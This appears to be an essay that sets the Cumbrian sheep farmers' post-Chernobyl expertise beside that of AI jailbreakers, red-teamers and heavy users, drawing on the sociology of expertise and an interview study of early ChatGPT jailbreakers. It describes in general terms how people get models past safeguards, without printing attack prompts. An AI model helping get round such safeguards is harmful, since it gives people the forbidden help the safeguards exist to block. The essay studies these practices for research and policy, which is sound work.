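# What jailbreakers, red-teamers and heavy users know about AI models

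## The sheep farmers of Cumbria and the people who probe AI models

Experience-based expertise is skill and knowledge that people gain through long practice and that no certificate recognises. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term for people such as the hill sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, who had to deal with government scientists after fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident fell on their land in 1986. The spread of AI language models since 2022 has raised the question of whether some of the people who use them have this kind of expertise too. Some try to break the models for sport, for pay or out of worry about what the models can do, and others work or talk with them for much of the day. Many have no degree or research post in the subject, yet they often speak about a model's behaviour with great confidence, and developers sometimes pay them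 for what they find.

Much of what outsiders know about the farmers comes from Brian Wynne, who directed the Centre for Science Studies at Lancaster University. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on more than fifty interviews with farmers, their wives, officials and scientists, and on visits to markets and public meetings. According to Wynne, the farmers understood a good deal, including that much of the scientific advice did not fit a hill farm. He was arguing against a common view of the time that people who disregard scientific advice must have failed to understand it.

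### The ban on sheep sales

The reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, melted down on 26 April 1986 (Collins and Pinch, 2014, *The science of the lambs*). In early May, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the passing cloud onto the British uplands. Scientists and political leaders immediately dismissed the effects as negligible.

The readings soon contradicted them. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026), a history from a radiation protection perspective, dates the first high reading to 13 May 1986, when the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food found lamb from the Cumbrian fells at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and the limit for sheep meat was 1,000 per kilogram. On 4 June the ministry told Parliament that caesium levels were generally low (Hansard, *Written Answers To Questions*,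 1986). It said that some hill sheep and lambs had higher readings, but that these animals were not yet ready for slaughter, so "no specific action is required at present". On 20 June the minister, Michael Jopling, announced a ban on moving or slaughtering sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales, and assured MPs that nobody need worry about food in the shops (Hansard, 1986).

The ministry expected the ban to last three weeks. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, and the concentration in their flesh halves about every 12 days. After three weeks about 30 per cent would remain, so a lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram would fall to roughly 450, provided it took in no more caesium in the meantime. A three-week ban would have cost the farmers little, since few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August.

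On 24 July the government made the ban indefinite but reduced the area it covered, freeing some 280 holdings in south-west Cumbria. In a reply recorded in Hansard, Jopling promised to free more as soon as tests showed that caesium levels had fallen. Wynne writes that the restricted area in Cumbria originally covered about 500 farms and shrank within three months to a crescent of 150. Nisbet gives a much larger starting figure of 1,670 farms for England.

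An open-ended ban threatened to ruin the farms that remained. A hill farm rears one crop of lambs a year and has to sell them in late summer and autumn, before they eat what little grass the valley has. From 18 August the government let farmers sell sheep that were over the limit if they first marked them with indelible paint, but nobody could slaughter a marked sheep until it had passed a later test. The price of marked sheep collapsed. Lowland farmers bought many of them, waited for the caesium to clear and sold them at a large profit. The scientists still believed that levels would soon fall and advised hill farmers to hold on to their sheep. Some who took that advice also lost their compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

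By August 1990 the number of restricted farms in England and Wales had dropped by around 90 per cent, and then it hardly changed for ten years. Wearne (2012), in *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls*, a paper for the board of the Food Standards Agency, counted 8 farms in Cumbria and 327 in north Wales still under restriction, compared with 9,800 holdings across the United Kingdom at the start. The last controls ended on 1 June 2012, and ministers revoked the underlying orders that November, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*.

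The restrictions ended because the agency changed how it calculated risk. It had been checking whether each sheep exceeded 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. It now estimated how much radiation a person who ate a lot of local lamb would receive in a year, which was at most 0.21 millisieverts, against a reference level of 1. Some farmers, mostly in Wales, opposed the change. They accepted that the meat was safe but feared for the reputation of Welsh lamb.

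### A mistake about soil

Two separate failures lie behind these events, one of which was a mistake about soil chemistry. Scientists had based their understanding of caesium on alkaline clay, which binds it so firmly that roots cannot take it up. A lamb grazing on clay eats the fallout once, from the surface of the grass, and then clears it from its body. The Cumbrian fells have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile, so roots draw it up into new grass and the lambs eat it again. Researchers had studied such soils before 1986, but for physical properties such as erosion, and had not looked at how caesium moves through them chemically.

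Other scientists corrected this over about two years. Beresford, Adamson and Howard (1987), in *A comparison of 1986 and 1987 caesium activities of vegetation*, reported on 70 sites in and around the restricted part of west Cumbria. At most of them, the caesium in the vegetation had fallen to less than 30 per cent of its 1986 value. The sites where it had stayed comparatively high had acid, organic soils, except for one saltmarsh contaminated by effluent from a nuclear plant. Livens and Loveland (1988), in *The influence of soil properties on the environmental mobility of caesium*, then ranked Cumbrian soils by their capacity to hold caesium and combined the ranking with a map of the fallout. The area they identified as most vulnerable closely matched the one still under restriction. By February 1988 the ministry had grown more careful. When asked in Parliament how long plants would go on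 taking up caesium, a minister declined to make a prediction until he had seen the results of new research (Hansard, 1988).

The farmers did not contribute to this diagnosis. They could see that the forecasts kept failing, and they drew conclusions about the forecasters, but they could not learn from their work how caesium binds to clay. Some ecologists later told Wynne's team that they had known how caesium would behave on the fells and had warned the government, but that its advisers thought like physicists and ignored them. Wynne left the matter open for further research. If the ecologists were right, the knowledge neglected in this part of the case came from credentialed scientists.

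### What the farmers knew

The other failure was that officials and scientists ignored what the farmers did know about sheep, grass and running a hill farm. This knowledge was not written in any manual, and farmers passed it from one generation to the next by word of mouth and by working together.

Wynne's most vivid example is a field trial of bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. Scientists tested whether spreading it on pasture would keep caesium out of sheep. They put different amounts on different plots, fenced sheep in on the fellside and compared them with sheep on untreated ground. The farmers objected that their sheep were used to roaming open fells, with no fences even between farms, and that they would lose condition in an enclosure and spoil the experiment. The scientists went ahead, but according to Wynne they later quietly abandoned the experiments for the reason the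 farmers had given.

The trial's published results don't fit this story as neatly. Beresford, Lamb and colleagues (1989), in *The effect of treating pastures with bentonite on the transfer of 137Cs*, found that caesium in the sheep's tissues fell, but that ewes on repeatedly treated pasture ate 39 per cent less and lost 18 per cent of their body weight. Wynne acknowledges in a footnote that the scientists suspected the bentonite, but objects that they ignored the fences. However, they reported the weight loss specifically for ewes on the repeatedly treated plots. If the sheep on untreated ground were fenced in the same way and kept their weight, bentonite is the likelier cause, and the farmers correctly predicted that the sheep would waste but were mistaken about the cause.

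The evidence on grass is firmer. Officials advised farmers to keep lambs a little longer on the valley pastures, which carried less caesium than the fell tops. This was sound radiation science. *Chernobyl radiocaesium in an upland sheep farm ecosystem* (Howard and Beresford, 1989), a study of a west Cumbrian farm from July 1986, reports that caesium in the sheep fell on enclosed pasture and rose again when they returned to the open fell. But a hill farm has very little valley grass. One farmer said that with the extra lambs on it, it would "be reduced to a desert in days", and the damage would carry over into the next year's breeding. The government conceded the point that same summer by introducing the scheme for marked sheep, which Nisbet records as a response to overgrazing.

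Smaller episodes had the same pattern. One official expected caesium levels to fall once the sheep were eating imported fodder such as straw, which, according to the farmer who told the story, no sheep would eat. The rules required farmers to give at least five days' notice of how many sheep they meant to sell and at which market, although the choice of day depends on prices, weather, pasture and the state of each animal. The farmers also learned about measurement by watching it up close. One described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, but only three failed when the man with the counter tested them again. The counter had to be held firmly against the sheep's backside, which was difficult because sheep jump about.

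Relations later improved, at least locally. The farmers came to trust scientists from a nearby research station, the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology at Merlewood, who listened and admitted what they did not know. In 1997 radiation scientists spent months discussing alternatives to the monitoring scheme with farmers, their unions and conservation bodies. One proposal was to give sheep a compound that reduces the uptake of caesium in the gut. Farmers or other parties rejected many of the proposals, some because they would have harmed protected land and others because they would have spoiled lamb's image as a natural product. Monitoring stayed in place. Nisbet thinks this approach worked well and that the government should have started it in 1986.

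### Windscale and the source of the caesium

The crescent of farms that stayed under restriction lay close to Sellafield, formerly called Windscale, a large nuclear reprocessing site on the Cumbrian coast. In 1957 a reactor there caught fire, burned for some days and spread iodine and caesium over much the same hills. Nearby farmers had to pour away contaminated milk for several weeks, and the authorities kept much about the accident secret. In 1986 many farmers suspected that the caesium on their land had come from Sellafield all along.

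Scientists answered by pointing to the caesium isotopes. Caesium from a reactor is a mixture of caesium-137 and caesium-134, and caesium-134 decays much faster, so the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 rises with age. The ratio would be about ten to one in old material from Sellafield and about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl. For a year or more, the scientists at public meetings said this settled the matter. Wynne writes that it was later admitted that only about half the caesium was from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. In the 1987 survey, though, the ten most radioactive vegetation samples had a ratio of about 2.8 to one, far nearer to Chernobyl's than to Sellafield's.

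When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted the isotope argument, many began to talk about the 1957 fire. The interviewers came to see that this was the answer, though they had first taken it for a change of subject. The farmers could not check the ratio themselves, so they judged it by the record of the people who vouched for it, which included the fire and the promises of no effects and of three weeks. Some had also asked the ministry for pre-1986 measurements from the fell tops. The ministry first sent a document with only later data, then figures for the coastal lowlands. These farmers reasoned that the ministry either was hiding the measurements or had never taken any.

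None of this made the farmers sure where the caesium came from. Several still believed privately that it came from Sellafield. One pointed out that steam from the plant's cooling towers struck the fells just where the readings were highest. Another said his theory was that "we don't know". Few would say any of this to a reporter, partly because they had relatives and neighbours who worked at the plant. They had good reason to distrust the certainty of the official account, and they proved right about that, but a lifetime of working with sheep gave them no way to tell one source of caesium from another.

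### Language models and their safeguards

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, such as a single question or a long conversation, it calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. It picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the passage and starts again. The calculation uses a network of numbers, often many billions of them, which are random before training. During training, the network predicts each next piece of vast quantities of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right pieces more likely. Further training rewards answers that people or other models rate highly, or that pass an automatic check. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use models of this kind, and many such models can now also search the web, run code and operate other software.

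The developers choose the design of the network, the training text and the rewards, but not the numbers that training produces. Nobody can tell from reading those numbers what the model will do with a given request. An engineer can use a bridge's drawings to calculate what load it will bear, but no such calculation exists for a language model. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out from the numbers what steps the network carries out, with partial success so far.

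Developers therefore learn what a model does largely by trying it. They can try only a small fraction of the inputs that millions of users will think of, and the same question can get a different answer each time, because the model picks partly at random among likely continuations. Rewording a question or asking it in another language may also change the answer. A developer who tests a model on short questions in English and assumes it will behave the same way far into a long conversation in Welsh is making the same kind of inference the scientists made when they generalized from clay to peat.

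Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to try to stop a model from giving harmful help, for instance with a weapon or a fraud. Training teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Filters are usually separate programs that check the model's input or output and can block either. Developers also monitor conversations for patterns of misuse and may close an account as a result. All of these safeguards make errors, so a harmful request may get through, and a nurse may be refused an answer to an ordinary question about an overdose.

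### Jailbreakers, red-teamers and heavy users

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, though researchers differ on how wide the range has to be. Jailbreakers are people who look for jailbreaks. Some want the forbidden answer, while others enjoy the puzzle or want the reputation or prize money.

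Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses and report them. The name comes from military exercises, in which a red team plays the enemy. AI developers employ red-teamers, hire them from outside firms, and sometimes run a bug bounty, a standing offer of payment for reported weaknesses. They also use automated red-teaming, in which a program or another model attacks the system. A red-teamer and a jailbreaker may do exactly the same thing, but the red-teamer reports the finding to someone who can fix the fault.

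Heavy users work with or talk to models for many hours a week without trying to break them. They include programmers who delegate most of their coding to a model, translators, novelists, and people who talk to one every evening for company. They come across a model's habits and lapses while doing something else, much as the farmers came across the radiation counter.

Jailbreakers, red-teamers and heavy users are overlapping groups. A programmer may use a model all day, jailbreak it at night and send the result to a bug bounty program. The groups also overlap with credentialed researchers, whose standing on AI models rests on a degree, publications or a research post. Some red-teamers have doctorates in machine learning, while others have no technical training. Dividing these people into experts and amateurs would therefore misclassify many of them.

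The farmers' warnings about grass came from their daily work and others could check them, but their suspicions about Sellafield came from thirty years of secrecy, and their skill with sheep could not confirm them. The same distinction helps in asking what people who probe AI models know. A jailbreaker who repeatedly gets past a model's safeguards plainly has a skill. They may also have opinions on why the method works, how dangerous the model is, or whether it has subjective experience, and it is an open question how many of these opinions the skill supports. It is also unclear whether the hours heavy users put in give them knowledge like the farmers' knowledge of their fells, or mainly a feeling of familiarity.

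The farmers had to take an interest in caesium because their livelihood was at stake. A farmer who misjudged his pasture lost lambs that year and the next. Many of the people who probe AI models, by contrast, chose to do so as a pastime or a job, can leave when something else looks more interesting, and lose little if their theory of a model is wrong. A translator whose income depends on how one model behaves is in a position closer to the farmers'.

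## When experience counts as expertise

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, argued that the Cumbrian farmers were a small group of specialists, whose knowledge of hill sheep was as hard to acquire as anything the ministry's scientists knew. People in Cumbria who didn't farm sheep had no more of that knowledge than the officials did. Collins and Evans therefore disagreed with the many sociologists who took the case as proof that the public has scientific expertise of its own.

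Since the 1970s, sociologists had shown that experiments alone do not settle scientific arguments, and that scientists also rely on trust, reputation and negotiation. This made it harder to claim that people should defer to scientists because scientists have special access to the truth. It also left no obvious reason to exclude anybody from technical decisions. Collins and Evans, sociologists themselves, thought there had to be some limit on who took part, and they based it on experience.

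### Specialists with and without certificates

Collins and Evans call people like the farmers experience-based experts. They reject the usual phrase, "lay expertise", because a layman is by definition not an expert. They also limit the term to people with specialist abilities, because counting a skill as common as conversation, however difficult it is to master, would make nearly everyone an expert.

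Collins and Evans count people as experts if they have worked on the matter in question, rather than drawing the usual line between certified scientists and everyone else. The sheep farmers therefore count as experts, but most scientists do not, because Collins and Evans treat a scientist who speaks outside their specialism as an ordinary citizen.

Their main argument for this comes from physics. A dispute over whether someone has detected gravitational waves may involve only a dozen scientists, who have the same degrees as thousands of other physicists. Unlike the rest, they have done the experiments or worked on the theory, usually for years and alongside others doing the same. If experience is what counts even in physics, it seems arbitrary to require a farmer to have a certificate. Collins and Evans add that scientists just outside a dispute are often surer of the answer than those involved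 in it, because they hear about it through journals, colleagues and the news, which leave out most of the doubts.

Under this rule, someone who left school at sixteen and has spent two years doing little except trying to break AI models might have considerable standing on how models break, while a computer science professor who has never tried would have no special standing.

### Contributory and interactional expertise

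Collins and Evans took their grades of expertise from their own working lives. A sociologist who studies physicists begins with no expertise in physics. After years of conversation, the sociologist can follow the arguments and discuss them in a way that interests the physicists, but still cannot build a detector. Collins and Evans call this fluency in the language of a specialism, without the ability to practise it, interactional expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to practise the specialism well enough to add to it. Even interactional expertise is hard to acquire. Collins tried to gain it in the study of amorphous semiconductors and failed completely.

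Collins had more success with gravitational waves. In an interview with NJSTS (2013), a Nordic journal of science and technology studies, he described a test in which he answered questions as if he were a gravitational wave physicist, alongside real ones. Nine people read the dialogues and tried to work out who was who. Seven could not tell, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist. This was a single small test, but it suggests that fluent talk is poor evidence that a person can do the work.

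The farmers were in the opposite position. They could do the work but could not describe it in terms that persuaded the ministry's scientists. Collins and Evans argue that two groups can combine their knowledge if one learns the other's language, and that the group that learns it is then responsible for combining the knowledge properly. The scientists could have learned from the farmers but were reluctant to try, so the farmers needed an intermediary who spoke the language of science, such as a Greenpeace scientist. A jailbreaker who can get past a model's safeguards but cannot explain the method to a machine learning researcher may also need an intermediary.

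### Why practice is not enough

Experience counts as expertise only if it has produced a skill that people without the experience lack. Collins and Evans give lying in bed in the morning as an example of experience without expertise. Some people have done it for decades, but anyone else could do it just as well at the first attempt.

Collins and Evans's other example is astrology. Drawing up an astrological chart is a real skill that takes long training, and a beginner could not pass as a practised astrologer. Yet Collins and Evans would not consult an astrologer about a technical decision, because they reject the whole field. They therefore separate the question of who is good at a field from whether the field is relevant, which has to be decided first.

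Collins and Evans admit that they have almost nothing to say about how to choose the relevant fields. The best criterion they offer is continuity between bodies of knowledge. A farmer's knowledge of sheep connects with a radiation ecologist's, so the farmer could reasonably join the ecologist's discussions. An astrologer's knowledge has no such connection with astronomy. Otherwise, they rely on what Western science currently accepts, and acknowledge that this may change.

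This gap is serious in a field as new as the probing of AI models. If anyone could get past a model's safeguards at the first attempt, jailbreaking would take no more expertise than lying in bed. A user with an elaborate theory of a model's moods, shared with a circle of people who all find it convincing, could be more like the astrologer. The hours people have put in do not show which of them resemble the farmers.

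Two of Collins and Evans's cases come closer to red-teaming. When scientists investigated claims of psychic powers, or the claim that water "remembers" substances once dissolved in it, they sometimes brought in stage magicians. Collins and Evans worried that this let scientists reject an unwelcome idea without doing the slow work of testing it. But they also saw a sensible reason for it, since magicians know from long practice how people are deceived and scientists mostly do not. The other case is computer hackers. Collins and Evans considered their expertise equal to that of the "lead users" whom computer companies consult about their products, though they noted that the companies were less pleased to hear from hackers.

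### Technical questions and political ones

People can have a right to a say in a decision without knowing anything about its technical side. Collins and Evans imagine that London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before the Chernobyl accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would then have an owner's say in what happened to the sheep, but the farmers would still have all the knowledge of grazing.

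The two kinds of contribution also differ in whether people have to join the discussion themselves. A government can find out what owners or citizens want by holding a vote or a survey, and an owner can send a solicitor to speak for him. People with a skill have to take part themselves, because technical discussions keep raising points that no one expected and a solicitor can't exercise the skill for them.

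Collins thinks that politicians do harm when they present a political reason as a technical one. His example in the interview with NJSTS is Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa resisted the use of antiretroviral drugs against AIDS. According to Collins, Mbeki could properly have said that the country could not afford the drugs, or that he did not want it to depend on Western drug companies, and voters could have agreed or disagreed. Mbeki instead claimed that scientists were divided over the drugs' safety, when they strongly agreed that the drugs were safe.

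Separating the two kinds of question sometimes means giving the public a smaller role. In 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask for carrying spent nuclear fuel, in front of an audience and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that nothing would convince anyone who was not convinced by this. Other experts noticed that there were no rails beyond the point of impact to pierce the flask, and that the wagon carrying it had no wheels to dig into the ground and make the impact worse. Few viewers could have known that these details mattered. People who see a screenshot of an alarming answer from an AI model may judge it just as quickly, without being able to see how the user obtained it.

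### AIDS activists, farm workers and parents

In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how people with AIDS in the United States began in the late 1980s to object to the way researchers tested new drugs. The activists knew that some patients in the trials had their capsules analysed to find out whether they were getting the drug or a placebo, while others shared their pills or secretly took additional medicines. Trials with strict rules were therefore producing muddled data, and the activists argued that trials which patients were willing to follow would give more reliable results.

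The AIDS activists also studied immunology and statistics, read the journals and went to the conferences. By the early 1990s some of them sat on the committees that planned federally funded trials. Collins and Evans think the activists had something to contribute from the start and should have been brought in earlier, but researchers listened only after the activists had acquired interactional expertise. Collins and Evans also mention some doubts about the campaign's success. The activists may have had to adopt the manner and perhaps the opinions of scientists, and it is unclear how far they spoke for everyone with AIDS.

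Experience as a patient also had limits. Many activists wanted regulators to approve drugs that raised the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer. In 1993 the European Concorde trial found that starting the drug AZT early raised the count but did not improve survival. Some activists then began to ask for larger, slower trials. They had learned how patients behave in a trial by taking part in one, but they could not learn that way whether a higher CD4 count would mean a longer life.

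The dispute over 2,4,5-T took place on British farms. Collins and Evans call the chemical an organophosphate pesticide, though it is a herbicide from a different chemical family. A scientific advisory committee concluded that it was safe if users took the appropriate precautions. Farm workers answered that nobody could take those precautions under real working conditions. For example, a worker told to spray only in still air will spray in the wind if the employer wants the field finished that day. The workers didn't need toxicology to make this point, because the committee's conclusion depended on an assumption about farm work, which they knew more about than the committee did.

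Their union also collected reports of miscarriages and birth defects in families who had come into contact with the spray. The reports were a good reason to investigate, but miscarriages and birth defects happen in any large group of families, and the workers' experience could not show whether the spray had caused these. A worker could be an expert on whether anyone follows the instructions without being an expert on what the chemical does to a foetus.

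Parents who blamed the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine for their child's autism are the hardest case for trusting experience. In a 1998 *Lancet* paper, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children with bowel and developmental disorders, and reported that the parents of eight of them linked the start of the symptoms to the vaccine. Other parents came forward with similar stories. These parents had long and close experience of their own child and often noticed before any doctor did that the child had stopped talking, and there is no reason to doubt most of what they saw.

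They could not see the cause. British children had their first dose at 12 to 15 months, and the signs of autism often become noticeable during the second year. With hundreds of thousands of vaccinations a year, many children were bound to show their first signs soon afterwards even if the vaccine had no effect. Telling coincidence from cause requires comparing vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Anders Hviid and colleagues, 2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found that autism was no more common among the vaccinated. The *Lancet* had retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010.

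When Collins and Evans were writing, the number of British children getting the vaccine was falling. They cited the scare as an example of how the public can be wrong, and noted that hardly any scientists supported the supposed link. Their definitions also help explain why the parents' experience did not count as expertise here. Bringing up a child doesn't give a parent practice in telling a vaccine's effects from other changes at that age, and ten more years with the same child wouldn't either. Collecting stories from a thousand such parents would not help much, because parents who noticed nothing have no story to send in.

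### Wynne's objection

Collins (2016), in *Preprints*, a web page of his papers, recalls that he and Evans meant their paper as a small addition to their field and were surprised by how much opposition it met. One opponent was Wynne, who had written the Cumbrian study. Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, attacked what he called propositionalism, roughly the habit of treating a public dispute as a disagreement about whether some statement is true. Wynne (2008) returned to the point in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, saying he had never shared Collins and Evans's assumption that the essential question was how much expertise members of the public have.

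Wynne argued that people who disagree with official experts often disagree about which questions matter. Suppose a regulator asks how likely a new crop is to harm human health, while the people who object to the crop want to know who needs it and who will control the seed. If officials insist that the issue is risk, anyone who still objects after hearing the risk figures appears ignorant or irrational. Wynne pointed out that people can reject knowledge because they think it is false or because they think it is irrelevant. A scheme that sorts people by how well they can answer a fixed question addresses only disagreements about what is true.

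He also argued that scientific assessments often rest on an unstated choice of which question to ask. His example, in a separate interview with NJSTS, is the European Food Safety Authority, which assesses genetically modified crops on terms set by the European Commission. The agency treated the European Union as a single environment, although growing conditions differ between Finland and Greece, and Austria has many organic farms whose crops could be contaminated by modified ones. A 2010 draft law would have let countries refuse an approved crop, but only on non-scientific grounds. Wynne and his colleague Fern Wickson objected that a country might have good scientific grounds that the agency had not considered. The law the EU adopted in 2015 still ruled out grounds that conflicted with the agency's environmental assessment.

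Collins and Evans (2003), in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys*, answered their critics in the same journal issue as Wynne's attack. They had already conceded part of his case in their original paper, writing that scientists in an unsettled field may be working on questions that do not match the public's concerns. They treated deciding which concerns matter as a political question on which every citizen has a say. Collins, Weinel and Evans (2010), in *The politics and policy of the Third Wave*, recommended asking and answering as many technical questions as is reasonable, and publicising the answers widely, before making the final decision, which is always political.

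This answers part of the objection well, because some people will be better able than others to answer any given question, and it is useful to know who they are. But Wynne doubted that anyone could separate the two stages so cleanly, and the crop dispute supports him, since the Commission's choice of question reached the public as a scientific finding. AI developers could do the same. When a company chooses what to ask red-teamers, it also chooses whose experience is relevant. If it asks only whether a model will help to make a weapon, it may learn a lot about weapons but nothing about what happens to lonely people who talk to the model every night.

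### When to trust intuition

Neither side in this argument explained how experience turns into skill, or why it sometimes produces only confidence. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took up that question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein admired experts and had studied fire commanders who seemed to know what to do without comparing options. Kahneman was more sceptical, partly because as a young man he had helped select officers for the Israeli army and found that his confident predictions were nearly worthless. They expected to disagree about when to trust intuition, but mostly agreed.

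They settled on two conditions. The environment has to be regular, so that the signs a person notices are reliably connected with what happens next. The person also needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those connections. A gambler may play roulette for thirty years and see the result of every spin immediately, but there is no pattern to learn. Where the connections do exist, a person who never finds out which judgements were right cannot learn them. Confidence is not a good guide, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

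Kahneman and Klein drew on a survey by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that livestock judges, chess masters and test pilots tend to perform well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists and people who select staff tend to perform badly. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. A user who asks an AI model leading questions about its inner life may be making a similar mistake if the answers depend on how the user asks.

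The two conditions help show what the Cumbrian farmers knew. A farmer who put too many sheep on a pasture saw the result within weeks, and again the next year. Caesium has no taste or smell, and nobody measured it in the farmers' sheep before 1986. Yet Collins and Evans credit the farmers with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland, because a nuclear plant had stood nearby since soon after the Second World War. That seems too generous, as farmers could keep sheep beside the plant for forty years without getting any feedback about radiation.

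Someone who tries to jailbreak a model gets feedback within seconds, since the model either refuses or answers. It is much harder to find out whether the answer is correct or would be useful to a criminal, and most people who obtain one never do. It is also uncertain how regular models' behavior is. A model can respond differently to the same words, and developers keep replacing models and changing their filters, so what a person learns may no longer hold a few months later. But different models may have enough in common for the skill to carry over.

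### Knowing how and knowing that

Skilled people often cannot explain what they do. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. *Propositional knowledge*, an essay on the standard philosophical account of knowledge, describes the first kind as knowledge that people have put, or could put, into words, such as the fact that a cyclist has to turn the pedals. A cyclist shows the second kind, knowing how to ride, by staying upright.

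Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, worked out in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) how cyclists keep their balance. A cyclist who starts to tip to one side steers towards that side. For a given angle of tilt, the sharpness of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the turn need only be a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not stop a beginner from falling off. Knowledge that people show in performance but have not put into words, or cannot, is called tacit knowledge.

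Scientists also depend on knowledge that isn't written down. In 1974 Collins published a study of British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. The plans were in print, but he found no laboratory that had succeeded using written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. The builders had left some of what they knew out of the papers because they did not realise it mattered.

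Finding out whether jailbreakers or heavy users have this kind of knowledge requires watching them work, because interviews will miss part of it and may produce wrong explanations even when the skill is real. In the bentonite trial, the farmers correctly predicted that the sheep would waste away but were probably wrong about why. A jailbreaker can likewise be very good at getting past a filter while holding a false theory of how it works, so the theory needs separate evidence.

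### The argument to be tested

The case for listening to people who probe and use AI models intensively can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Practice makes people better at some task that concerns the behaviour of AI models.
2. Their advantage comes from knowledge, and not from luck or from the number of attempts they make.
3. Credentialed researchers largely lack this knowledge.
4. The knowledge bears on questions that people have to answer when they make judgements about safety and policy.

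If all four are true, judgements that leave this knowledge out are worse than they could be.

A list of impressive successes is weak evidence of knowledge, because people can succeed by luck. Suppose an unskilled attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting past a model's safeguards, independent of other attempts. Someone who makes 300 attempts then has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, of succeeding at least once. If a thousand people make one attempt each, about ten will succeed, and those ten may gain a reputation for skill while nobody hears of the other 990. To test for knowledge properly, researchers have to count the failures, give everyone the same number of attempts, and check whether the same people do well again.

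The third premise compares practised outsiders with credentialed researchers, some of whom spend their days attacking models and may have learned the same things in the same way. The premise holds only if the outsiders know something that these researchers do not. Knowing more than a professor who works on something else is not enough. The premise would also matter much less if researchers could easily get the same knowledge by running automated attacks.

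Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the question. A person may know how to get a forbidden answer out of a model without knowing how much harm the answer could do, and a government deciding whether to restrict the model needs to know both. Wynne would add that the government may be asking the wrong question, and that heavy users might be the first to notice.

The conclusion also depends on decision-makers receiving the knowledge in a form they can use. The Cumbrian farmers told the officials what extra lambs would do to the valley grass, but the officials did not know enough about hill farming to see that the farmers were right. Decision-makers can also make the opposite mistake and give weight to confident claims that the speaker's experience does not support. Even if all four premises are true, they justify consulting people on matters they have practised, but not giving them special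 authority over what risks a society should accept.

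## What jailbreakers and red-teamers learn by doing

After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, people began posting screenshots of answers it should have refused to give. Within weeks, researchers were interviewing some of them. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) reports on 28 video interviews from December 2022 and January 2023, totaling almost 27 hours. The researchers posted a preprint in 2023, and the journal *PLOS ONE* published the study in January 2025.

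The researchers first approached people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. This works well for finding members of a small scene, but it misses people who kept their methods private or gave up after early refusals. The group was also mostly male. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to take part. One interviewee, Jonathan Stray, later joined the analysis as an author.

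After the first interview, the researchers decided they needed to see examples, so they asked later participants to share their screens and attack a model live while thinking aloud. They hoped this would bring out tacit knowledge. They did not give everyone the same task or score the results, so the study describes how these people work but can't show how skilled they are.

### Who the interviewees were

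The interviewees' employers included Microsoft, Google and several universities, and one interviewee worked in inventory at a weed farm. The others included senior scientists, an artist, a game designer, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their computer systems) and a person who was not working.

Eight of the 28 had a doctorate and six more had another postgraduate degree. Two had left education after high school, one had dropped out of a community college, and one answered "self-taught". So "uncertified" describes only some of them. But the degrees are weak evidence of skill, because no one could take a degree in attacking chatbots in 2022. By Collins and Evans's standard, the expertise of both the inventory worker and the senior scientist would have to rest on what they had done with the models.

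None of them had been doing it with ChatGPT for more than two months. Some had practised on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, but their experience was still short compared with the decades people can spend in older occupations such as farming.

### Five features of the activity

Inie and colleagues asked people what they called the activity. Six said "prompt engineering" (a prompt is the text a user gives a model), four said "red-teaming", and others suggested hacking, gaming, scrying or spellcasting. The researchers chose "red-teaming" because of five features they found in the interviews.

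Red-teaming is limit-seeking. Someone who asks a model for a recipe wants it to work as intended, whereas a red-teamer wants it to do something its creators tried to prevent. Red-teaming is also non-malicious, and it is manual because people write the prompts themselves instead of having a program generate them. It is a team effort, even among people who have never met, because they constantly build on each other's prompts. It also requires what the paper calls an "alchemist mindset".

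Two of these features follow partly from how the researchers chose their subjects. They looked for people who shared their results openly, and they were interested in attacks written by hand. They also acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. The interviews therefore can't show that jailbreakers in general are harmless.

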